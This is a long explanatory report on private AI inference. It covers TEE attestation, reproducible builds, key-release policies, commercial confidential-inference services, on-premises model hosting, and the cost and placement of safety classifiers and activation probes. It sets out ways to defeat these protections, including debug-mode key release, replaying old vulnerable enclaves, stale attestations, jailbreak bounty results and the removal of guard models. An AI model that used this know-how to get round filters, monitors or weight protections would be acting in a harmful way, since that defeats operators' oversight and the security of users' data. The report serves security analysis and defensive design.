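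The loader's machine must first pass attestation. A TPM measures each stage of its boot, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the result shows that the machine is running the reviewed code with debugging turned off. Anthropic is also exploring a version in which outside parties check the code and run their own key servers, so that Anthropic could no longer approve a new loader by itself.

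Ideally, the hardware would encrypt the loader's memory to guard against a malicious hypervisor and some physical attacks. This protection was missing in 2025 because methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator weren't well established. Anthropic said that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor.

This bears on the dispute about insiders at Amazon. As described, the loader would be a strong defence against an intruder in Anthropic's own inference software or an Anthropic engineer acting alone. It would do much less against a cloud company's senior staff, who control both the building and the hypervisor. Anthropic called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict what it would lead to. Anthropic also suggested that the loader could later limit outgoing data itself, or require a safety classifier's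 signature before running a request.

### Matching the fingerprint to the source code

Attestation gives the customer a fingerprint of the software. To learn anything from it, the customer has to know which source code produces that fingerprint and whether the code is safe. Publishing the source isn't enough, because a company could publish clean code but run a version with an added line that copies prompts to a file. The hardware would then sign an accurate fingerprint of the altered version.

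Reproducible builds let other parties check that a program was built from a given source code. Normally, two people who compile the same source code get slightly different files, because the tools insert things like the time of the build or use different versions of a library. With a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source gets the same file and therefore the same fingerprint. One party builds the program and publishes it, and the others build it themselves only to check that their copies match. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packing it into a container and producing the final signed image.

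If a build isn't reproducible, investigators can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this takes skill and is easier to get wrong. The parties can also use a program that a third party has already built and checked, and trust that party.

NVIDIA argues that companies don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code. In practice, they can agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, and reproducible builds or outside audits may be needed only for the most sensitive work. This is realistic about businesses that guard their software as closely as their weights. But a customer who accepts a signature in place of the source has to trust whoever signed it. If the operator signed it, the customer is relying on something close to the promise that the hardware was supposed to replace.

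The machines that build the software also need protection, because an attacker who controls them can put malicious code inside the TEE before anybody measures it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that the tools for building one type of TEE program were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough network access could have replaced them. If everybody builds with the same compromised compiler, comparing the programs' fingerprints won't reveal the tampering, because they will all match.

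Code with a matching fingerprint can still have bugs. The intruder at NEAR AI in November 2026 used a flaw in the inference software, which runs inside the protected area and handles readable text. The usual remedy is to keep the trusted program small, with as few outside libraries as possible. Anthropic's loader does this, but a TEE that contains a whole inference server has much more code to defend.

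### Mistakes that leave the hardware intact

An implementer can also undo the protection even when the chip has no fault. The simplest example involves debug mode, which TEEs generally offer so that developers can look inside a program while writing it. If the KMS releases keys to a program in debug mode, an attacker can start the approved software in that mode and read the weights from memory.

*Is private inference real yet?*, a public tracker of private inference services, found in May 2026 that the Phala models on RedPill, a live service, all started from development images with a script that set up remote login for the operator. The hardware's measurements included the script, so the attestation accurately described a machine that the operator could enter. The tracker noted that no check on the customer's side could fix that.

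Loose key policies are harder to spot. A policy may contain a forgotten rule, perhaps left over from testing, that lets some other machine decrypt the weights. Or the policy may be strict, but forty people may have permission to edit it. Any of them, or anyone who steals one of their logins, can then obtain the weights.

Old software can also expose the weights. Suppose version 1 of a loader has a serious bug, and the operator replaces it with version 2. If version 1's fingerprint stays in the key policy, an attacker who controls a host can start version 1 again, wait for it to pass attestation and receive the key, and then use the bug to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another word for a TEE). The operator can prevent it by deleting the old fingerprint, but both versions usually run side by side for a while during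 an update, so someone has to remember to delete it afterwards.

Operators face the same choice with the chip maker's firmware. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, outdated firmware on an Intel machine triggers a warning but does not block the connection, because whether it matters depends on which known flaws apply. This is a reasonable compromise for keeping a service running, but customers with very sensitive data have to read the warnings.

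An attestation can also be out of date. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's private processing service and found that its attestation reports contained no fresh challenge from the client, so someone who had extracted a key from a server could have kept presenting the same report indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this.

### Private inference services in late 2026

Apple, Meta and Google were the first large companies to offer this kind of protection to ordinary users. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users use Meta's AI on their messages. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs on its TPUs. All three companies say that even they can't read what users send.

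Apple, Meta and Google differ in how much of their systems outsiders can check. By the end of 2025, Apple had published parts of the source code for its most security-critical components and given researchers an environment in which to study the system. It also kept a public log of the encryption keys it advertised, which makes it harder to give one targeted user a different key from everyone else. Trail of Bits had found that Meta's design allowed this kind of targeting. The firm also rated Meta's lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, since changing a single instruction could create a back door that outside reviewers would be unlikely to find. Meta then made some progress, but neither its builds nor Apple's were fully reproducible. Google had released a summary of an audit by NCC Group but no source code for the service. This comparison is unfair to Meta, because its faults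 are public mainly thanks to the detailed reviews it allowed.

Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, offers businesses encrypted inference through Model Vault, its service for running its models on machines dedicated to one customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encryption launched on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge to Model Vault users. The customer installs a small program called a proxy, which checks the server's attestation for both CPU and GPU and sends nothing if either check fails. The proxy encrypts each request with the server's public key, and only attested machines hold the private key that can decrypt it.

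Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the proxy's checks depend on the server's processor. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a fresh challenge and examines the evidence itself, with help from an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel machines, a service run by Intel examines the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks. The AMD method requires trusting fewer outside parties, but Cohere notes that a third party can later verify Intel's tokens and not the AMD results, which the proxy signs with a temporary key of its own. A bank that has to show a regulator how it handled customer data might therefore prefer Intel.

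Cohere publishes the approved fingerprints in signed releases, and a public log records them. It also describes the software inside the TEE as open source and reproducibly built, so that customers can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. At the launch, Kerner reported that Cohere planned to open-source the full serving software, so customers would be wise to check that the source for their version is available. The green shield in Cohere's web application proves little, as Cohere says, because nothing ties the display to the connection that carries the customer's data.

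Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that customers don't need to trust. That is true only for customers who examine the code or rely on someone independent who has, since Cohere wrote both the protected software and the proxy that checks it. Customers can't inspect some of the firmware from the chip makers and the cloud company because it is closed source, and attestation can show only that it is genuine and which version it is. The operator can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they are for, and it can shut the machine down.

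Smaller providers have tried other ways of making updates visible. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, NEAR AI records each change to its software's fingerprint on a public blockchain, and one compatible client stops connecting after a change until someone has reviewed and accepted the new version. This lets customers decide whether to accept new server software, but every update may interrupt their service.

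OpenAI is at an earlier stage. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers, about two months after first presenting its plans. Prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, and OpenAI says that others can independently verify the security of these machines. How useful this is to customers will depend on whether OpenAI publishes the approved fingerprints and lets outsiders rebuild the software behind them. The company still calls the product an alpha, has given no date for general release, and is adding the confidential computing capacity that a wider launch would need. It also offers a companion system, Private Safety Processing, for automated abuse checks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that the company sees only the category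 and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more.

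## Running the model on hardware the customer controls

A customer that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its prompts anywhere. Even the best private inference service requires customers to send their prompts to another company's data centre, and to trust the chip there and whoever checked the code. If a hospital summarises patient notes on a server in its own building, no outside company holds the notes, so the hospital doesn't need a promise about retention. Notion had such a promise from Fireworks but couldn't check it. The hospital can still be hacked, and a court can still demand its records.

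Cost is another motive. Knight (2026), in *GPUs alone won't carry enterprise AI pilots into production*, reports that token bills are pushing companies towards open-weight models. Data sovereignty, the wish to keep data under one's own control and one's own country's laws, is also a motive. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) adds a worry about dependence on a few providers, since three account for roughly 88% of US companies' production use of AI through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models and would gain if companies shared that worry.

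Dell, which sells the servers, says that 67% of AI workloads now run outside the cloud, according to NVIDIA's account of Dell's conference in May 2026. But that figure includes colocation, where a company puts its own servers in someone else's data centre. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its guide for such deployments even counts a rented cloud account as an environment the customer controls. The argument for keeping prompts in-house is strongest when the customer owns the machines and keeps them on its own premises, because a cloud company still runs the hardware it rents out.

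### An open model with its own filter

The simplest approach is to download an open-weight model and run a guard model beside it on a server with enough accelerator memory for both. One of the servers in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* has eight GPUs with about 816 GB of memory in total. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model fit but leave almost no room for the KV cache. At 1 byte per parameter, half the memory is free, and a guard model fits easily.

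The customer also needs people to install the serving software, patch it and replace broken parts, and has to keep the server busy to benefit from batching. A small company whose server sits idle all night may well pay more per answer than a cloud company that keeps the same chip busy with requests from many customers.

Before loading the weights, the customer should check that nobody has altered them. OpenSSF (2025), a group that works on the security of open-source software, describes a signing format for this. The publisher signs a list of every file in the package, including the settings and the tokeniser, with a hash for each. If the check fails, someone may have changed a file or the source may not be trustworthy. A successful check shows who signed the model, but not whether it is safe to use.

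In return, the customer decides what the filter blocks. A security company can let its analysts ask about malware, which a public service might refuse to discuss. The customer can also train linear probes on the model's activations, because these are on the customer's own accelerators, and can keep its own safety logs. The model stays the same until the customer replaces it.

The customer gives up the strongest closed models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. By May 2026 it could choose from many open models, such as DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4, which may be good enough for summarising notes but less suitable for harder work. It also gives up moderation by the developer. Google Cloud describes a separate layer of protection around its hosted Gemini models, which customers can't configure and which is meant to stop the models from producing child sexual abuse material or copyrighted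 text. A company that downloads an open model has to supply any such layer itself.

### Closed weights at the customer's site

Developers of closed models have been slow to put their weights on customers' hardware. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* (2025) described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first proprietary frontier model due to become available on customers' premises. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't support this for their latest models. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Google released Gemini for air-gapped sites, which have no link to outside networks, and offered a preview of a version for connected sites.

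More companies joined in 2026. Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok among the models for Dell servers on customers' premises. NVIDIA also names Deepgram, which keeps the weights of its speech models encrypted on the sites of regulated businesses. OpenAI had a smaller part in Dell's announcement. Its coding agent, Codex, would connect to data that customers store on site.

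Google's connected version shows how much control a developer may want to keep. According to Google Cloud's documentation from mid-2026, the customer buys a server built exactly to Google's specification, with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs in confidential VMs, which need a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking them. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the VMs shut down until it returns. The only model on offer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line.

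Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the machines "Google-managed hardware", which seems accurate. The customer owns the server, decides who may use it and can shut it down, but can't run the model without Google's continuing approval. A hospital that wants its system to keep working through a long internet outage would be better off with an open model or the air-gapped version.

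### How NVIDIA divides trust

NVIDIA's guide to proprietary models on self-hosted virtual machines, last updated in June 2026, describes a general design for this arrangement. The developer delivers encrypted weights and a ready-made virtual machine, called the guest image. The customer's staff start it on approved hardware, and a key service releases the model key after attestation, much as in the cloud. NVIDIA argues that this design protects both the developer's weights and the customer's data, whereas selling access through an API protects only the weights and running open weights protects only the data.

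NVIDIA assigns each party something to control and something it must not be able to reach:

| Party | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, guest image, rules for releasing the model key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Which data goes in, who may use the service, what to log and keep | Readable weights or model keys |
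| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network and storage | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Application developer | The gateway, prompt handling and user permissions | Readable weights or the provider's keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved fingerprints and the key service | By default, administration of the host or the virtual machine |

A hospital may be both the data owner and the platform operator. Its staff can turn the server off or cut its network connection, but they can't look inside the virtual machine running on it, because the guest image has no remote login and no administrator's command line.

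NVIDIA says the design covers threats including an administrator reading the virtual machine's memory, an attacker copying readable weights from a disk, someone extracting keys from the places where virtual machines normally store secrets, and someone attaching debugging tools. It does not cover a malicious guest image from the model provider, flaws in the inference code, an application that logs prompts, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels (clues such as timing or power use that leak secrets) or physical attack. It also can't prevent denial of service.

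Two of these exclusions matter more here than in a cloud. Physical attack is the worst for the developer, because a dishonest customer, unlike a thief at a cloud company, owns the security cameras and can keep the server on a workbench for a year.

A malicious guest image is a risk to the customer, who can't read the virtual machine's memory even though it runs on the customer's network. The customer's main protection is control over where the machine may send data. In the set-up that NVIDIA describes with the security company Fortanix, the virtual machine contacts only Fortanix's attestation and key services and other approved addresses. This is a good precaution, but any encrypted channel to the developer can also carry the customer's prompts. A cautious customer would allow no such channel, or would run the attestation and key services on its own site.

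In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads its keys and policy into a key service on the customer's premises. Fortanix also offers its services over the internet. NVIDIA gives the model provider control of the policy in either case, but the customer's administrators can reach a key service in the customer's building and might be able to edit the policy there. A compromised key-release administrator is one of the excluded threats.

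### Two parties check the same machine

Mutual attestation is meant to deal with the malicious image. In ordinary key release, only the developer checks the machine. In the system that Red Hat was developing with the open-source project Tinfoil in October 2025, the user checks it too. The developer makes its usual check before releasing the key to the weights, and the user sends data only after checking that the TEE is running the approved model and inference code.

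The second check lets a customer refuse any image other than the one it agreed to. Suppose an auditor has examined version 12 of the developer's image and confirmed that it stores no prompts. If the developer quietly delivers version 13, the fingerprint no longer matches and the customer's software sends nothing. Without an auditor, or source code that produces the same fingerprint, the customer learns only that it received what the developer meant to send. Cohere's customers face the same limit in the cloud, but a customer running the model on its own premises can also block network access.

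### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for protecting the developer's model. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying that it "protects the model from the customer". The standard covers closed models and open models that a company has fine-tuned on its own data, since those weights can be valuable too.

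The manifest is a signed file that travels with the weights. It identifies them and lists the software fingerprints and hardware evidence that a machine must present to get the key. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the policy. The key service also records in advance which manifest it trusts, so an attacker can't present a looser one. The machine must renew its permission regularly, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

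Requiring two signatures makes it harder for a single administrator to loosen the policy, as in the stolen-login attack on a cloud key service. But the custodian still runs the software that hands out the key. A developer would probably want someone other than the customer as custodian, or a key service that runs inside a TEE.

There is still little evidence that it works. OPAQUE says that it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. Outsiders can test much less. Pogorelec reports that the public demonstration runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key and synthetic evidence instead of evidence from a real chip. In Siddique's run, the program released the key for the approved fingerprint and refused it for a changed one. All 91 public tests passed, but they use made-up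 certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the rules work as written, but a developer would still have to test the actual servers.

OPAQUE acknowledges two further limits. Checking a signature can't detect that an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip. An approved fingerprint also doesn't make the software safe, because a serving program that can export weights can still do so after it passes attestation.

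### Whether customers guard their machines well

A typical customer is unlikely to secure its servers better than a large cloud company. AWS designs its own hardware to keep its staff out, while a hospital may have a handful of administrators who can log in to everything. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, warns that many organisations adopting open-weight models aren't addressing the risks. Nobody seems to have tested customers' own servers the way Dragos tested hosting companies, so it is hard to say how bad the problem is.

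Supporters of self-hosting can answer that the hospital already stores the patient records. An intruder who can reach its AI server can perhaps reach the database too, so sending the notes to an outside company would only add a second place to steal them from. A break-in at one hospital exposes only that hospital's data, whereas the largest breach Dragos found probably exposed many customers' requests. A hospital can also disconnect its AI server from the internet, which a public service can't do.

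These replies are good where prompts are concerned, though a log of everything the doctors asked would be a new target for attackers. They are strongest when the outside host has weak security. A company with poor security that already keeps its records in a large cloud gains little by moving its prompts to a server on its own premises.

None of the replies helps with closed weights. The developer would be placing copies at dozens of sites, each with its own staff and locks, and relying on the chip to protect the weights at even the least secure site. The hardware is also hard to run. NVIDIA notes that one widely used version of the Ubuntu operating system doesn't include everything the host needs for confidential VMs, so the operator has to install special builds or use a newer version. If a customer can't manage this, the key service will refuse its machine, which protects the weights but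 leaves the customer without a model.

### Who updates the filters, and who can remove them

When users find a new way around a filter, a hosted service can update the filter for all its customers at once. A customer running its own open model has to notice that a better guard model exists, test it and install it, so some will still be running last year's version.

The developer can do more when the weights on site are closed. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* says that Google provides ongoing updates for its on-site Gemini models. In NVIDIA's design, every new guest image needs a registered fingerprint before the key service releases a production key (NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists this among the items to confirm). The developer can force a lagging customer to update by withdrawing approval for the old image, but this causes an outage if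 the customer isn't ready.

No technical barrier stops a customer from deleting the guard model around an open model, or from retraining the main model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A business has its own reasons to keep a filter, such as protecting its users and avoiding lawsuits, and a criminal would have downloaded the same weights anyway. The guard model therefore protects the customer from misuse by its users, but it does not protect the public if the customer itself intends harm.

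A developer of closed weights can put the filter inside the guest image. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that sees readable prompts or answers to run inside the attested area, and that would include a guard model. If the customer removes the filter, the fingerprint changes and the key service withholds the key. The developer has to build the filter itself, because NVIDIA's *Scope* leaves guardrails out of the design. The developer also won't learn of blocked requests unless the customer agrees to share them, so a user can keep trying new wordings without the developer noticing. A customer who managed to extract the weights from the hardware could run them without a filter.

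## What moderation costs and which machine it must run on

A filter inside the guest image takes up memory and computing time on the accelerators that run the model. Moving the filter to a separate machine frees those accelerators, but the operator has to pay for that machine and send it readable text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that checking every exchange with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. Operators therefore prefer much smaller classifiers, and the cheapest kind works only on the machine that runs the main model.

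### Four places for the check

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, a common estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also use. An 8-billion-parameter guard model therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, while a linear probe may perform a few hundred thousand. The table gives rough figures for the four usual arrangements.

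| Where the check runs | Extra memory | Extra delay | What that machine must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on a CPU | About 1 GB of ordinary memory | Roughly a tenth of a second for a short prompt | Text |
| Guard model on its own accelerator machine | 16 to 80 GB on a separate chip | Tens of milliseconds per check, plus the network trip | Text |
| Classifier on the main model's accelerators | Space taken from the KV cache | About 2 milliseconds per token in one test | Text or activations |
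| Probe inside the inference server | Under 1 MB | Up to about 100 milliseconds before the first token in one test | Activations |

A small classifier can run on the API server's own CPU, so the text doesn't have to go to another machine. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025 to spot attempts to override a model's instructions, has 86 million parameters in its larger version. Processing a 500-token prompt takes it about 86 billion operations, or roughly a tenth of a second on a CPU that sustains a trillion operations a second. Such a small model can learn to recognise familiar kinds of attack, but it will probably do poorly on requests that are harmful only in context.

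Larger guard models need an accelerator. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters, which take up about 24 GB at 2 bytes each. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, runs in 16 GB and the larger on a single 80 GB chip, because OpenAI stores most of the weights in about half a byte each. Customers can write the policy that gpt-oss-safeguard applies and change it without retraining the model, but the model takes extra time because it writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

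An operator who runs the guard model on its own virtual machine can replace it without changing the main model. One guard model can also serve many main models, since it needs only their text. In a confidential service, however, that machine needs its own attestation and keys, because otherwise the operator would expose every prompt by sending it there to be checked.

A customer can also pay for a hosted filter. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering service, accepts text from models that run outside Bedrock. The customer then needs no accelerator for the filter, but has to send AWS the text to be filtered. A hospital that installed a model on site to keep patient notes in-house would have to send AWS any notes it wanted filtered.

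Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a guard model check text without decrypting it, but this needs a lot of memory. In the *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tests, running a separate Llama Guard on encrypted prompts added about 140 GiB of memory use and filled a second H200 GPU. Running it together with the main model on the same encrypted data added almost no memory. The check caused no delay because generating a 200-token answer under encryption took far longer.

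In ordinary serving, an operator can avoid the extra machine by running the classifier on the main model's accelerators, but this takes up memory and slows responses. A 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s leaves about 20 GB free. An 8-billion-parameter guard model would take 16 GB of that, so the server could hold far fewer conversations at once. The safeguard in *ADTGuard* (2026) ran on the same GPU as the main model and added about 2.3 milliseconds per token for a single user, or 2.4 seconds over a 1,024-token answer.

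A classifier that runs on the same accelerators as the main model can also reuse the main model's computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the main model as a detector. This detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size. They also tested linear probes, which did about as well as a classifier 2% of the main model's size and required almost no extra computation.

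A probe adds almost no arithmetic, but it can still slow the service. Reflection AI built a probe to detect cyber misuse of its model Beam. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a small running memory of the conversation, so it is slightly more complex than a linear probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) served Beam on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs and released each token only after its score had arrived. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, output with 64 users fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

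Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the server used 25% more GPUs. Sharing a GPU is more efficient unless one extra GPU can score tokens for several such servers, which Reflection didn't test.

### Blocking, parallel and streaming checks

The delay that users notice also depends on when the check runs. In a blocking check, the main model doesn't start until the filter has cleared the prompt, so the user waits for both. In a parallel check, the two start together and the service holds back the first token until the filter has finished. If Beam's server takes 288 milliseconds to produce a first token, a guard model that needs 36 milliseconds adds no wait when run in parallel. The operator wastes some computation on prompts that the guard then rejects, but very little if it rejects one prompt in two thousand.

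Answers are harder to check because they arrive bit by bit. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for three ways of doing it. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, v the number the model writes per second, M the number of sentences and D the time for one check. The total times are:

one check at the end = N/v + D

stopping to check each sentence = N/v + M × D

checking each sentence while the model writes the next = N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(M × v)) + D

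The "max" term in the last formula is the time by which the guard falls behind on each sentence. It is zero if the guard finishes before the model has written the next one. The average answer in SentGuard's tests had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. For a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the formulas give these times:

| Method | First text appears after | Answer is complete after |
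|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Stopping to check each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Checking while the model writes on | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Checking while the model continues writing is clearly best at this speed, but a faster model changes the result. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 445 tokens a second for one user of a small model on a B300. At that speed, the model writes a sentence in 22 milliseconds, faster than the guard can check it, and the checks add about 0.24 seconds to an answer that takes 0.36 seconds to write. An operator that buys faster accelerators for its main model may therefore have to speed up the guard as well.

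In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), each guard model ran on a single GPU alongside a main model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. On average, all of them kept up with even the faster 8-billion-parameter model. Individual checks can still be slow, and a service that doesn't wait for them lets unchecked text through.

Releasing unchecked output is riskier when the model works as an agent, because a command may have deleted a database before the filter's verdict arrives. In a chat, a late verdict means that the user has read a few harmful sentences. An operator can show chat text early and still hold every agent command until the filter clears it.

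### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed cost figures for a filter in commercial use. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were text classifiers trained on examples that another model generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". These rules allow help with chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making banned chemicals. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing cost and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

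The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic replaced them with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both, because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run, because it used a larger model to check answers.

Anthropic next built a cascade. A cheap classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second one, which Anthropic had trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In the final version, a linear probe on the activations of the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the cheap classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs:

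| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design uses over 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a smaller main model with the same second-stage classifier, because the classifier would still need the same amount of computing.

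In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final design on a month of live Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it affect the answers. It flagged 0.05% of queries, down from 0.38% for the original design, a drop that Anthropic advertises as 87%. Most of that drop came before the probe was added, since the later version of the separate classifiers in the table refused only 0.073%. The final design refused slightly more than the two designs before it, although all these rates are low enough that few ordinary users would notice.

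To test robustness, Anthropic paid outsiders up to $35,000 to find jailbreaks that worked on eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one such failure in the final design and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

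One failure is too few to show that the final design is the most robust. Testers would have found one or two failures in the same number of attempts at the failure rate of the cascade of text classifiers, and three or four at the rate of the separate classifiers. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the main model between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme eventually found universal attacks on the cascade of text classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The results are good evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced the cost without weakening the filter, but only modest evidence that it made the filter stronger.

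### How the probe scores a token

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations for one token, *w* and *b* are the learned numbers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

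Cunningham and colleagues needed two adjustments to make such a simple classifier work well. They averaged the sums over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training toward the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each label covered a whole exchange, so without this weighting, training would have penalised the probe for giving a low score to any harmless opening of a harmful exchange. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which requires storing one number per conversation.

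On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it read every layer, which was better than the lightweight text classifier and almost as good as the one from Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, which would frustrate chemists if a flag meant a refusal. In the final design, a flag only sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The two tended to make different mistakes, so the combination did better than either one alone.

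### The cost of a cascade

Let c₁ be the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second and p the share of exchanges that the first one passes on. Every exchange gets the first check, but only some get the second, so the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In Anthropic's cascade of text classifiers, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of this, the same share that the paper reports. Sending fewer exchanges to the second would therefore save little, since the cascade would still use 0.333 units even if the second received none.

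A nearly free probe removes most of the cost. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.433. This again agrees with the paper. The cost is then nearly proportional to p, the share of exchanges escalated, so halving p would roughly halve the cost.

The formula explains only part of the 5.4-fold saving that Anthropic reports for the cascade of text classifiers. Checking everything with the second classifier would cost 1 instead of 0.433, so the cascade should cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3. Switching to the newer classifier had already cut it by a factor of 3. Together these would give a 6.9-fold saving, which is more than Anthropic reports. The difference comes either from rounding in the inputs or from overheads of running two classifiers that the formula leaves out. In either case, the newer classifier saved more than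 the cascade did.

Google DeepMind found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to a large language model. One version made fewer errors than the large model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The large model must have handled only about 2% of the prompts, according to the formula. Google has since added probes that detect cyber misuse to its public Gemini services.

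The formula leaves out missed attacks. A harmful exchange that the first check clears never reaches the second, so if the first check misses 5% of attacks, the cascade misses at least 5%, even if the second check is perfect. In its cascade of text classifiers, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted a larger p.

### Only whoever runs the model can run the probe

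An outside company that uses a model through an API can add a probe only if the operator sends it the activations, which are much larger than the text. Reflection's probe reads 5,120 values for each token, or about 10 KB at 2 bytes each, while the token's text takes up four or five bytes. A server limited to sending 1 megabyte a second could send the activations for only about 100 tokens a second. The activations also carry information about the conversation, so the operator would have to protect them as carefully as the text.

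Someone with the weights and a transcript can reproduce the activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested how much worse a monitor performs without the original activations. They trained monitors on four open models to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used the original run, and others used a replay with the same words in a different chat format, a replay with an added system prompt, or a paraphrase. Monitors on the original run always did best. The best replay came within 0.014 on AUROC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while paraphrases did clearly worse.

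An auditor could therefore run a probe after the fact, at least for simple behaviours like these. But the auditor would need the weights, the text and enough accelerators to run the whole model again, which removes the probe's main advantage. For a closed model, the developer would also have to trust the auditor with the weights.

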